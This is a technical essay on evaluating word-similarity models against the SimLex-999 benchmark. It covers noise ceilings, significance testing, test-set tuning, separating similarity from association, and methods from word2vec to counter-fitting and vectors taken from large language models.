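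A model can agree with people better than people agree with one another. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes, each with some randomness. Richie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of the annotators' labels, compared all three on 100 new items, and repeated the process 100 times. On F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the two annotators averaged 0.58 with each other, while the classifier averaged 0.67 with them. The classifier did better because it had learned the rule behind the annotators' choices and always chose the likelier class, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one by chance. It could still agree with the annotators less than they agreed with each other when it lacked a variable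 that strongly influenced their decisions.

Richie and colleagues name the SimLex-999 paper as an example of the mistake, and suggest that there was less need to pay for new ratings than Hill and colleagues thought. Their criticism of the ceiling argument is fair, but Hill and colleagues also wanted a new dataset because WordSim-353 gives high scores to pairs like clothes and closet, which are related but not similar.

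In SimLex-999 there is even more room above the human figures than in the simulation, because the target is an average over many people. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates how reliable such an average is. If two single raters correlate at $R$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters should correlate at

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With $R$ = 0.67 and about 50 raters for each pair, this gives 33.5/33.83, or 0.99. With 36 raters, the fewest for any pair after the exclusions, the result still rounds to 0.99. Even if the exclusions had inflated $R$ from a true value of 0.50, the average of 50 raters would have a reliability of 0.98. On these assumptions, the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a model could reach given the noise in the human data, is about 0.99. The exclusions matter for the 0.67 and the 0.78 but hardly affect this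 ceiling.

The formula makes generous assumptions, though. It treats all disagreement as independent noise and assumes that a second group of raters would come from the same pool and take the same survey. Gerz and colleagues provide something close to a real test, because they had new people rate 170 of the SimLex-999 verb pairs for their own set. The two sets of averages correlate at 0.91, which is far above 0.78 but below the roughly 0.97 that the formula predicts when one group has only ten raters per pair. Chance in the choice of pairs does not easily explain the gap between 0.91 and 0.97, since the approximate 95% interval around 0.91 is 0.88 to 0.93.

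The new raters came from a different website, more than half were British, and their survey contained only verb pairs. Any of these differences could shift the ratings slightly, and averaging would not remove the shift. For a model meant to judge verbs as English speakers in general do, 0.91 is a more realistic target than 0.99. A model that scores higher than 0.91 would be matching the habits of this particular group of raters.

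At least one language model has already passed 0.78. In *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate the SimLex-999 pairs, using instructions close to the original ones, and its answers correlated with the published ratings at 0.86. GPT-4's answers were therefore closer to the average human rating than a typical single rater's are. That does not make GPT-4 "better than human", because the average human rating is the standard here by definition, and no person or model can improve on it.

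It is fairer to ask how many people it takes to do as well as the model. In a second paper, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) calls this the "number needed to beat". Trott collected new ratings, averaged them over groups of different sizes, and found how large a group had to be before its average tracked the published ratings better than GPT-4 did. It took two people for judging whether an ambiguous word has related meanings in two sentences, three for how concrete a word is, and 11 for how positive or negative it is. For iconicity, meaning how much a word sounds like what it means, it took between five and eight, depending on how the number was calculated.

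Trott did not run this experiment on SimLex-999, but the noise model gives a rough estimate. If one rater scores 0.78 against the mean, the average of two raters should score about 0.87, slightly above GPT-4's 0.86.

### How much of a score is luck?

A model's ρ depends on which pairs happen to be in the test. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit the observed score reasonably well. First convert ρ to

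$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert both results back. For a model that scores 0.50, the intervals are as follows.

| Pairs | Number | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All of SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Nouns | 666 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Verbs | 222 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
| Adjectives | 111 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

The method was designed for ordinary correlations, and the true intervals for rank correlations are slightly wider. On the full set, the uncertainty is tolerable and shrinks as scores rise. At 0.80, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.82. On the adjectives, the intervals are so wide that scores of 0.45 and 0.55 each fall inside the other's interval. A claim that a model handles adjectives better than verbs therefore needs a large gap between the two scores to be convincing.

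Gerz and colleagues drew random subsets of 222 pairs from their 3,500 verb pairs to compare them fairly with the 222 in SimLex-999. Scores varied by up to 0.05 depending on the subsets, even with ten-fold cross-validation, which averages over several draws.

A confidence interval covers only how much the score might vary with other pairs chosen in the same way, not the effect of choosing pairs differently. SymPat, a model built from phrases in which two words can swap places (such as "X and Y"), scored 0.54 on the SimLex-999 verbs, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.63. It scored 0.33 on the full set of 3,500 verb pairs from Gerz and colleagues, who attribute such drops mostly to their set being larger and more varied.

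### Comparing two models

It is tempting to compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. This throws away information, because both models answered the same 999 questions. If the set happens to contain many hard pairs, both scores go down together, and the gap between them is steadier than either score. Steiger's test takes this into account. It needs three correlations: each model with the human ratings, and the two models with each other. It then computes

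$$Z = \frac{(z_A - z_B)\sqrt{n-3}}{\sqrt{2-2s}}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two scores after Fisher's conversion. The term $s$, which comes from the three correlations, estimates how far the two scores rise and fall together as the pairs change. A $Z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

Suppose model A scores 0.54 and model B scores 0.50. Their separate intervals overlap heavily. If the correlation between the two models' rankings of the pairs is 0.9, then $s$ is about 0.87 and $Z$ is about 3.3, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the correlation is only 0.5, then $s$ is about 0.38 and $Z$ is about 1.6, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

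The difficulty is that papers usually report only each model's ρ. Without the models' rankings of the pairs, a reader cannot work out how the two correlate and cannot run the test. Faruqui and colleagues complain that significance tests were consistently missing from comparisons of word vectors. Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, offer a way round this, the minimum required difference for significance. The reader assumes an upper limit on how strongly the two models correlate, and looks up the gap that Steiger's test would require at that limit. They suggest 0.9 as a sensible limit, on the grounds that two models that agree more than that are hardly different. These are their thresholds at the 5% level:

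| Dataset | Pairs | Models correlate at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| RG-65 | 65 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.092 |

On RG-65, one model has to beat another by at least 0.09 for the difference to be statistically significant, even if the two models are nearly identical. Rastogi and colleagues note that some published improvements on WordSim-353 were too small to be significant even under the most favourable assumption.

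They also say that a gap below the threshold can never be significant, which is too strong. Their figures match a one-sided test on two models that both score close to 0, where correlations vary most by chance. Models with high scores need a smaller gap. If two models score around 0.7 on SimLex-999 and correlate with each other at 0.5, a gap of about 0.03 is enough, not 0.052. The table is a good guide for the weak models of 2015 but too strict for stronger ones. Researchers comparing stronger models should publish the cosines so that anyone can run the proper test.

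### Tuning on the test

All of these calculations assume that the researcher chose the model before seeing its score. This assumption is easy to break with SimLex-999 because it comes as a single list, without the usual machine learning split into training data, development data for choosing settings, and test data used only at the end. A researcher who tries several settings on SimLex-999 and reports the best score has used the test data to choose the model.

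When Hill and colleagues introduced SimLex-999, they trained word2vec with vectors of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 dimensions and kept 200 because it gave the best results on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 itself. Choosing a setting by its test score inflates that score, but only slightly when there are five settings. If the settings are equally good, score around 0.5 and rank the word pairs very similarly (a correlation of 0.9), picking the best of the five adds about 0.01 through luck alone. Picking the best of a hundred adds about 0.02, as much as many of the improvements that papers report. The temptation to choose this way is greater with large language models, because a word's vector can be taken from any of dozens of layers.

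Splitting the 999 pairs also has drawbacks. Faruqui and colleagues point out that results can't be compared if every team makes its own split, and that small parts give unstable scores. They list several workarounds. Faruqui and coauthor Dyer had earlier tuned their vectors on one similarity dataset and tested them on all the others. Another team picked the settings with the best average over many tasks, so that the choice didn't depend on a single dataset. Rastogi and colleagues, who admit that their own work might suffer from the problem, used one group of settings for every dataset in their final results.

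Gerz and colleagues divided their verb set from the start into 500 pairs for development, chosen to cover the whole range from dissimilar to very similar, and 3,000 for testing. When they scored 11 models on both parts, the models ranked in the same order on the test pairs as on the full set, but in a slightly different order on the development pairs. A set of vectors built from hand-made resources such as WordNet scored highest on the development pairs, with 0.632 against 0.611 for Paragram+CF. On the test pairs Paragram+CF came first, with 0.624 against 0.600, so a researcher who chose by the development pairs would have picked the second-best model.

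## How can a test tell whether a model tracks similarity or only relatedness?

A model can score moderately well on SimLex-999 without distinguishing similarity from association, because the two often occur together. To find out what a score reflects, researchers can compare it with the model's score on a relatedness set, look only at strongly associated pairs, remove the effect of association statistically, or examine opposites and related pairs separately. Each of these checks can mislead, as the history of static word vectors shows.

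### Comparing scores on two kinds of dataset

If a model scores much higher on WordSim-353 or MEN than on SimLex-999, it has probably learned relatedness, because high ratings in the first two datasets mostly reflect relatedness. Hill and colleagues made this comparison for three sets of vectors trained on 850 million to a billion words of Wikipedia. The vectors came from word2vec and two earlier neural models, one by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston and the other by Eric Huang and colleagues.

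| Vectors | WordSim-353 | MEN | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 |
| word2vec | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 |

All three models did worst on SimLex-999, but the datasets contain different words, and some are harder than others. In another of Hill and colleagues' tests, word2vec scored 0.48 on the adjectives in SimLex-999, 0.38 on the nouns and 0.27 on the verbs, so the dataset's 222 verb pairs lower the overall score. Verbs can't explain the whole gap, because the score on nouns alone is still far below word2vec's 0.655 on WordSim-353. The share of easy pairs is a more serious difference. In WordSim-353, 103 of the 353 pairs are unrelated, and almost any embedding will rank most of those near the bottom. In SimLex-999, only 99 of the 999 pairs are unassociated.

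The datasets also differ in noise, and correcting for it slightly widens the gap between word2vec's scores on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 instead of narrowing it. WordSim-353 had only 13 to 16 raters per pair, and they agreed less than the SimLex-999 raters did. By the Spearman–Brown formula, its average ratings have a reliability of about 0.95, against 0.99 for SimLex-999. Noise in the ratings multiplies a model's score by roughly the square root of the reliability, so with perfect ratings word2vec would score about 0.67 on WordSim-353 instead of 0.655. The calculation is harder for MEN, whose scores are counts of wins. The only evidence available is that two of its creators rated the pairs independently and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

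One relatedness set is not enough, as the vectors by Huang and colleagues show. They were trained partly on whole documents, which should favour links of topic. Their scores of 0.623 on WordSim-353 and 0.098 on SimLex-999 suggest that they capture only relatedness, but they scored only 0.300 on MEN, the other relatedness set. Hill and colleagues call the simple explanation, that document-level training favours relatedness, "tempting" but doubt it. The choice of relatedness set can even reverse a ranking. When Hill and colleagues trained several models on 150 million words of news, a model built from compressed co-occurrence counts beat word2vec on MEN but lost to it on WordSim-353.

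A cleaner comparison would use the same pairs with two sets of ratings, one for similarity and one for relatedness. Hill and colleagues made this possible by having new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. Over all the pairs, the new ratings correlate with the old ones at 0.76. A model that reproduced the old ratings perfectly would therefore score 0.76 against the new ones, which limits how well the comparison can separate a model that tracks similarity from one that tracks only relatedness.

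### The most associated pairs

Hill and colleagues also scored the models on the third of SimLex-999's word pairs with the strongest associations. They added a fourth model, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg's version of word2vec, which uses grammatical dependencies (such as the link between a verb and its object) instead of nearby words.

| Vectors | All 999 pairs | 333 most associated pairs | Share of score lost |
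|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.098 | −0.037 | all |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.27 | 0.07 | 74% |
| word2vec | 0.414 | 0.26 | 37% |
| word2vec with dependencies | 0.446 | 0.347 | 22% |

This check keeps the raters and instructions the same, so it avoids most of the problems with comparing datasets. The result fits the idea that strong association leads the models to rank pairs like coffee and cup too high in similarity.

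Part of the fall may have other causes. The 333 pairs exclude all 99 unassociated ones, which are the easiest to place, so even a good model should score somewhat lower on them. The raters' agreement on the same 333 pairs would help show how much lower. The sample is also smaller, and the 95% interval around word2vec's 0.26 runs from about 0.16 to 0.36.

The 333 pairs counted as strongly associated include some with fairly weak associations. Win and dominate, the 364th pair by association, have a strength of about 4%, so the cut-off is only slightly higher, and a pair can qualify when roughly one person in twenty made the connection. Association within the group ranges from there to 68% or more, so a model can still use it to rank the pairs.

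Most importantly, the most associated third of the word pairs probably contains many opposites, since opposites tend to be strongly associated. A low score there may mean that the model overrates the similarity of opposites such as hot and cold, of related words such as coffee and cup, or both.

### Holding association constant

A partial correlation uses all 999 pairs and removes association by calculation. It needs three ordinary Spearman correlations: between the model and the human ratings ($\rho_{MH}$), between the model and association strength ($\rho_{MA}$), and between the human ratings and association strength ($\rho_{HA}$). The partial correlation is then

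$$\rho_{MH\cdot A} = \frac{\rho_{MH} - \rho_{MA}\,\rho_{HA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{MA}^2)(1-\rho_{HA}^2)}}$$

A straight-line fit predicts each pair's rank in the model from its rank in association, and a second fit predicts its rank in the human ratings in the same way. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of the two fits.

As an invented example, suppose that a model correlates with the ratings at 0.40 and with association at 0.60, and that the ratings correlate with association at 0.30. The partial correlation between the model and the ratings, controlling for association, is (0.40 − 0.60 × 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.91) = 0.22 / 0.76 = 0.29. Association therefore accounts for a good part of the 0.40, but not all of it.

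If the ratings instead correlate with association at only 0.10 and the other two correlations stay the same, the numerator becomes 0.34, the denominator 0.80, and the partial correlation 0.43, which is higher than the model's original 0.40. Association barely predicts the ratings in this case, so its influence on the model's scores is mostly noise, which the partial correlation removes. This case matters for SimLex-999 because similarity and association differ for many of its pairs.

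A high partial correlation therefore means that the model contains information about similarity beyond association. The model's ranking can still reflect association, as measured by their correlation, $\rho_{MA}$. A model that correlates with association at 0.60, when the human ratings correlate with it at 0.10 or 0.30, reflects association far more than the ratings do, whatever its partial correlation.

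The control variable is also imperfect. Most association strengths in SimLex-999 depend on the answers of only a few volunteers, and controlling for such a noisy measure removes only part of the association. Controlling for association can also remove some genuine similarity, since "student" probably brings "pupil" to mind because the two words mean nearly the same thing.

Concreteness, as well as association, could produce agreement between a model and people. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) examines this using a task in which people pick the odd word out of a group. The similarities implied by their choices correlated at 0.53 with similarities in how concrete the words are, controlling for the words' frequency, length and spelling. The same calculation gave 0.29 for word2vec, 0.17 and 0.22 for two versions of the language model BERT, and 0.06 for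 GPT-2. If people and a model both sort words partly by concreteness, they will agree somewhat for that reason, and a partial correlation that controls only for association will not remove the effect.

### Opposites and related pairs on their own

The last check separates the problems mixed together in the 333 pairs. Correlations within each group do this poorly, as Gerz and colleagues concluded about opposites, so it is better to look at where each group falls in the model's ranking of all 999 pairs.

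Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport (2015), in *Symmetric Pattern Based Word Embeddings for Improved Word Similarity Prediction*, tested this for opposites by dividing the ranking of word pairs by similarity into tenths. People placed all of the paper's seven example pairs, including new–old, bottom–top and receive–send, in the lowest tenth. Word2vec's skip-gram method placed all seven in the sixth tenth or higher, with bottom–top in the highest.

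Skip-gram vectors often encode a relation as a consistent direction, so king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. Schwartz and colleagues tested whether the same holds for opposites, using 200 questions such as "stupid minus smart plus life", where the answer is "death". Skip-gram answered 3.5% correctly, compared with an average of 56% on a standard set of analogies.

Errors on other kinds of pair look different. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, searched a strong set of vectors for "false synonyms", meaning pairs among the model's top 200 that people ranked at least 500 places lower. They found eight:

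- sunset–sunrise, south–north, go–come and groom–bride
- forget–ignore, girl–maid, happiness–luck and dinner–breakfast

The pairs on the first line are opposites of some sort. Those on the second are related, and some are arguably similar, but none are opposites. An overall score cannot show whether a model fails on the first line or the second.

Sorting the pairs takes judgement. WordNet labels fewer than half of them, and it has no label for the link between clothes and closet. Selecting associated pairs with low human ratings introduces a bias, because if a pair already has the lowest possible rating, the model can only err by overestimating it. Selecting pairs by association strength alone avoids this bias. The check also assumes that opposites should score low, which some researchers dispute.

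### Changing what counts as a neighbour

Word2vec learns from the words on either side of its target, so one way to improve it is to choose those words better, for example by grammatical dependency. In "She poured hot coffee into her cup", coffee is linked to hot, which describes it, and to poured, of which it is the object. It is not linked directly to cup, although cup is only three words away. Cup is also linked to poured, but as the place the coffee goes into, so coffee and cup no longer share neighbours in the same role. If tea replaced coffee in the sentence, it would have all the same neighbours in the same roles.

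In Hill and colleagues' test, the change raised the score on verbs from 0.27 to 0.38 and on nouns from 0.38 to 0.47, but the score on adjectives barely moved. The gain on the whole set was 0.032, which is significant by Rastogi and colleagues' thresholds only if the two models rank the pairs very similarly. The gain of 0.087 on the 333 most associated pairs is better evidence. Schwartz and colleagues later trained both models on 8 billion words and found that the dependency vectors scored lower than skip-gram overall, at 0.436 against 0.462, but still higher on verbs. The advantage on verbs looks real, but the overall advantage depends on the text and settings.

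Narrowing the window should have a similar effect, because words close together are more often grammatically linked. But Hill and colleagues gained almost nothing when they cut word2vec's window from ten words to two. With their model of compressed counts, the wider window did slightly better overall and clearly better on the most associated pairs. In the first version of their paper, they reported that narrow windows helped with adjectives and verbs but not consistently with nouns. That may be why Schwartz and colleagues, who used a sample of SimLex-999 pairs to choose the window, usually ended up with two words.

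Schwartz and colleagues dropped the window and counted only words that appear together in symmetric patterns such as "X and Y". The words in these patterns can swap places, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats", whereas those in "point of view" cannot. People mostly use such patterns to join things of the same kind.

Their program finds the patterns itself. It collects frequent phrases with two gaps and one to three fixed words, and keeps a phrase if at least 15% of the word pairs that fill the gaps occur in both orders. Eleven patterns passed, including "X or Y", "X as well as Y" and "X rather than Y". A word's vector records how often the word appears in one of these patterns with each other word in the vocabulary, adjusted for how common the words are.

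Opposites remained a problem, since people often say phrases like "hot and cold". Two of the eleven patterns, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", mostly join opposites. Schwartz and colleagues built one table of counts from the other nine patterns and another from these two, multiplied the second by about 7 or 10, and subtracted it from the first. Users can skip this step when they want opposites to count as similar.

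| Vectors | All pairs | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.462 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.307 |
| Symmetric patterns, switch on | 0.517 | 0.663 | 0.497 | 0.578 |

With the switch for opposites off, the pattern-based model scored 0.434, below skip-gram, so its overall gain came from its treatment of opposites. A weighted average of the two models' cosines scored 0.563, higher than either model alone, which suggests that they capture partly different information. Schwartz and colleagues turned the switch off for the similar and unrelated pairs of WordSim-353, where raters had to count opposites as similar, and skip-gram scored higher, 0.792 to 0.728.

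The patterns themselves also help somewhat. Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport later trained skip-gram models that differed only in the type of context (*Symmetric Patterns and Coordinations*, 2016). Symmetric patterns beat ordinary windows by up to 15% on verbs and 9% on adjectives.

### Learning from paraphrases

The next jump came from paraphrase data. The Paraphrase Database holds 220 million pairs of English words and phrases that probably mean the same thing. They were extracted automatically from large collections of translated text, on the principle that two English phrases with the same translation in another language are likely to be paraphrases. Coffee and cup may appear together in many sentences, but translators have no reason to translate them with the same word.

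Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, started from existing word vectors and adjusted them on word pairs from this database. For a pair of paraphrases $x$ and $y$, training reduces the penalty

$$\max(0,\ \delta - x\cdot y + x\cdot t_x) + \max(0,\ \delta - x\cdot y + y\cdot t_y)$$

Here $t_x$ is the word closest to $x$ among the other words in the current batch of training pairs, and $t_y$ is the word closest to $y$. The penalty disappears once $x$ and $y$ are closer to each other than to $t_x$ and $t_y$ by a margin $\delta$. A second penalty discourages the vectors from moving far from their starting values. Using the closest word should help with opposites, because if "cold" is in the same batch as "hot", it is likely to be the word that training pushes away.

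The adjusted vectors scored 0.56 with only 25 numbers per word, compared with 0.38 for skip-gram vectors with 1,000. A larger version started from GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and raised GloVe's score from 0.376 to 0.685.

Wieting and colleagues got that last figure by choosing the settings that scored best on SimLex-999 itself. Choosing them by WordSim-353 instead gave 0.667. They also tried choosing the settings that maximized twice the score on WordSim-353's similarity subset minus the score on its relatedness subset. That gave 0.640, which is the fairest of the three numbers and still far above any result from text alone.

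The vectors moved towards similarity, judging by their gains on the two datasets. The version that scored 0.685 on SimLex-999 gained 0.31 there, but only 0.08 (from 0.571 to 0.652) on the relatedness subset of WordSim-353.

### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting, the method of Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts finished vectors to fit a list of synonyms and opposites, without a large training run. The distance between two vectors is $d = 1 - \cos\theta$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In the formulas, $v$ is a word's original vector and $v'$ is its new one.

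For each pair of opposites $(u, w)$ in the list $A$, the method charges a penalty if the two are too close:

$$AR = \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\big(0,\ \delta - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big)$$

Mrkšić and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1. If the vectors for hot and cold start with a cosine of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty shrinks as the vectors move apart and reaches zero when they are at right angles. Moving them further apart doesn't reduce it, so opposites end up looking unrelated rather than pointing in opposite directions.

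For each pair in the list of synonyms $S$, the penalty works the other way:

$$SA = \sum_{(u,w)\in S} \max\big(0,\ d(v'_u, v'_w) - \gamma\big)$$

With $\gamma$ at 0, synonyms pay until they point in exactly the same direction. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 pays 0.4.

These two terms alone would move the listed words and leave everything else behind. If costly moves towards expensive, it may lose its place beside words that appear in neither list, and with it much of what the original vectors had learned from text. The third term prevents this:

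$$VSP = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j\in N(i)} \max\big(0,\ d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of words that were within a distance of 0.2 of word $i$ at the start. If word $i$ and one of these neighbours were 0.10 apart and are now 0.25 apart, the penalty is 0.15. If they have moved closer together, there is no penalty. So when a word moves, its neighbours tend to move with it.

The total to minimise is the weighted sum

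$$C = k_1\,AR + k_2\,SA + k_3\,VSP$$

and Mrkšić and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight. Their lists held 12,802 pairs of opposites, from WordNet and the Paraphrase Database, and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, all from the Paraphrase Database. The whole procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

| What counter-fitting used | GloVe | Paraphrase vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original vectors) | 0.41 | 0.69 |
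| Synonyms from the Paraphrase Database | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Opposites from WordNet | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The vectors that Wieting and colleagues had trained on paraphrases scored no higher when synonyms were added from a database already used in their training. Adding antonyms raised their score by 0.05. Even for GloVe, antonyms raised the score about twice as much as synonyms did.

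Counter-fitting corrected four of the eight false synonyms, moving the model's rank for each pair to within 100 places of the human rank. Three of the four were opposites and the other was happiness–luck. Girl–maid and dinner–breakfast stayed wrong. GloVe's nearest neighbours also improved unevenly. The nearest words to east changed from west, north and south to eastward, eastern and easterly. The nearest to British had been American and Australian, and after counter-fitting they included London and the BBC, which are related to Britain but not similar in meaning to British. Mrkšić and colleagues had not expected their method to improve relatedness scores, but the vectors still captured some relatedness afterwards.

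*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that counter-fitting moves each listed pair of words without accounting for where they end up relative to all the others. The paper replaces it with Attract-Repel, which compares each pair with rival words, an idea taken from the paraphrase training.

### What a thesaurus can buy

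The highest score of this period, 0.76, came from combining word vectors with WordNet and 4lang, a resource that turns dictionary definitions into small networks of concepts. In *Measuring semantic similarity of words using concept networks*, Recski, Iklódi and colleagues (2016) first fitted a regression that predicts the human rating of a pair from its cosines in six sets of vectors. This alone reached 0.72. They then added facts from WordNet, such as whether one word names a category that contains the other, and from 4lang. The 4lang definition of *forget* contains *know* with a marker meaning "before", which lets a program flag the two as opposites.

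This system learned from SimLex-999 itself. Recski and colleagues fitted the regression on the ratings of 900 pairs, tested it on the other 99, and repeated this ten times so that every pair was tested once. That is a proper way to test a regression, but the test pairs were not entirely new, because Wieting and colleagues had used all 999 pairs to choose the settings for the best of the six sets of vectors. The largest overestimates were all for related pairs, none of them plain opposites: girl–maid, happiness–luck, crazy–sick, arm–leg and breakfast–supper.

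Set side by side, the scores rise with the amount of ready-made knowledge that each method received.

| Method | Knowledge beyond plain text | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | none | 0.414 |
| Symmetric patterns with skip-gram | two patterns known to signal opposites | 0.563 |
| Paraphrase vectors | the Paraphrase Database | 0.685 |
| Counter-fitted paraphrase vectors | the same, and WordNet's opposites | 0.74 |
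| Hybrid regression | the Paraphrase Database, WordNet, dictionary definitions and SimLex-999 ratings | 0.76 |

In Mrkšić and colleagues' table of earlier results, the vectors that Manaal Faruqui and Chris Dyer built entirely from hand-made databases, with no running text, scored 0.58 on SimLex-999. That is well above the score of word2vec trained on a billion words of Wikipedia. Similarly, the best static vectors on SimLex-999 in *Comparative Analysis of Word Embeddings for Capturing Word Similarities* (2020) were from ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a database of facts about words.

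A program that looked up word pairs in a good thesaurus would pass all four checks. It would do better on SimLex-999 than on a relatedness set, still do well on the most associated pairs, keep a high partial correlation and rank opposites at the bottom. In a sense it would be tracking similarity, but its score would not show whether similarity can be learned from the way people use words, which is what many researchers use SimLex-999 to find out.

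Counter-fitting can also correct pairs that are in neither of its lists, though. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 large errors, of which eight were false synonyms and nine were pairs that the model had wrongly placed far apart. The method corrected eight of the 17, including five that were in neither list. Cat and lion, for instance, moved closer because of how other words had moved. Anyone who knows which resources a method used can see how far the benefit spreads by splitting the 999 pairs into those that the resources list and those that they do not.

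Higher scores on SimLex-999 also brought little improvement in the one application that Mrkšić and colleagues tried, a system that tracks what a customer wants during a conversation about restaurants. The system used word vectors to recognise, for example, that "pricey" means "expensive". It scored 68.6 with no vectors, 72.5 with plain GloVe and 73.4 with counter-fitted GloVe. It scored 73.2 with the paraphrase vectors without counter-fitting, although these were far ahead of GloVe on SimLex-999.

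Researchers could say what each static vector model had received because they added the thesaurus themselves. They mostly can't do this for large language models, whose enormous training sets almost certainly include dictionaries and thesauruses.

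## How is a word's vector taken from a large language model, and how much does the choice matter?

A static model such as word2vec is a table with one row for each word, so it has only one vector for "coffee". A large language model produces many vectors for the same word. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called its hidden state, using information from other tokens in the text. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers, so each occurrence of "coffee" has 64 hidden states in addition to its starting vector. These hidden states change with the words that come before "coffee".

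SimLex-999 needs one vector per word, so the researcher has to choose a layer, a text to put the word in, and a way to handle words that are split into several tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), by Kawin Ethayarajh, reports that in three early models (ELMo, BERT and GPT-2), a single fixed vector explained on average no more than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states across contexts, at any layer.

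### The starting vectors

The option that takes the least compute is to take the vector from the model's table of starting vectors, often called the input embedding table or layer 0. A token's entry is the same wherever the token occurs, so it is a static vector and doesn't distinguish between a word's senses. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of "mouse", whose rodent and device senses share one entry.

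Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces are also a problem. The course notes for Stanford CS224u give the example of "kitten", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "kit" and "ten". The embedding table has entries for the two pieces but none for "kitten", and averaging the pieces brings in whatever "kit" contributes to other words.

Layer 0 of a language model can do quite well on SimLex-999. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested every layer of several models. In one comparison RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored highest at layer 0, with 0.510. Word2vec scored 0.442 in the same tests and GloVe 0.371. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, left layer 0 out of their study of eight language models, on the grounds that it reflects the identity of the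 word form more than its meaning.

### The word on its own

The next option is to give the model the word alone and take the hidden state at some layer. If the tokenizer splits the word into pieces, there are several hidden states to combine. Bommasani and colleagues tried taking the minimum, maximum, or mean in each dimension, as well as using only the last piece's hidden state, and the mean worked best across their models. Averaging has a drawback in models that process text from left to right, as most large language models do. Such a model computes the hidden state for "kit" without any information about the "ten" that follows, yet that hidden state makes up half of the average for "kitten".

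The bare word is also an odd input for a model trained on running text. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, measured how much this matters in ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They trained regressions on the hidden states at each layer to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness, emotional tone and the age at which people learn the word. To correct for chance fit, they subtracted the result of the same regression on shuffled data. Placing the word in a sentence raised the median result by 0.112 on the R² scale, where 1 is perfect prediction, and helped for all 58 properties.

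The choice of layer matters too. The final layer was not the best one for any property in any of the ten models. In the models that process text from left to right, fewer than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. One plausible reason is that the last layers of these models help predict the next word, which is a different task from representing the current one.

This makes it hard to interpret the broadest recent comparison of old and new word vectors. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) took vectors for about 80,000 bare words from 13 models and tested them on analogies, using vector arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Some of the results are below.

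| Model | Type | Analogies correct |
|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 (OpenAI) | text-embedding model | 41% |
| Gecko-001 (Google) | text-embedding model | 40% |
| GloVe | static | 35% |
| word2vec | static | 32% |
| LLaMA2-7B (Meta) | language model | 14% |
| LLaMA3-8B (Meta) | language model | 5% |
| Mistral | language model | 5% |

LLaMA3 scores far below vectors from a decade earlier, but this may reflect how its vectors were extracted more than the model itself. Mahajan and colleagues used the final hidden state of a bare word, which combines the input and the layer that Tikhomirova and Wulff found weakest. Analogies are also a poor guide to similarity in the SimLex-999 sense, as skip-gram's trouble with opposites showed.

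### An average over many sentences

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the solution that many later studies have used. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing the word and averaged the word's hidden states across them. The averaged vectors scored much higher than vectors from the word alone, and scores on SimLex-999 kept rising as they added sentences. The table gives the best layer in brackets. XLNet is another model of the same period.

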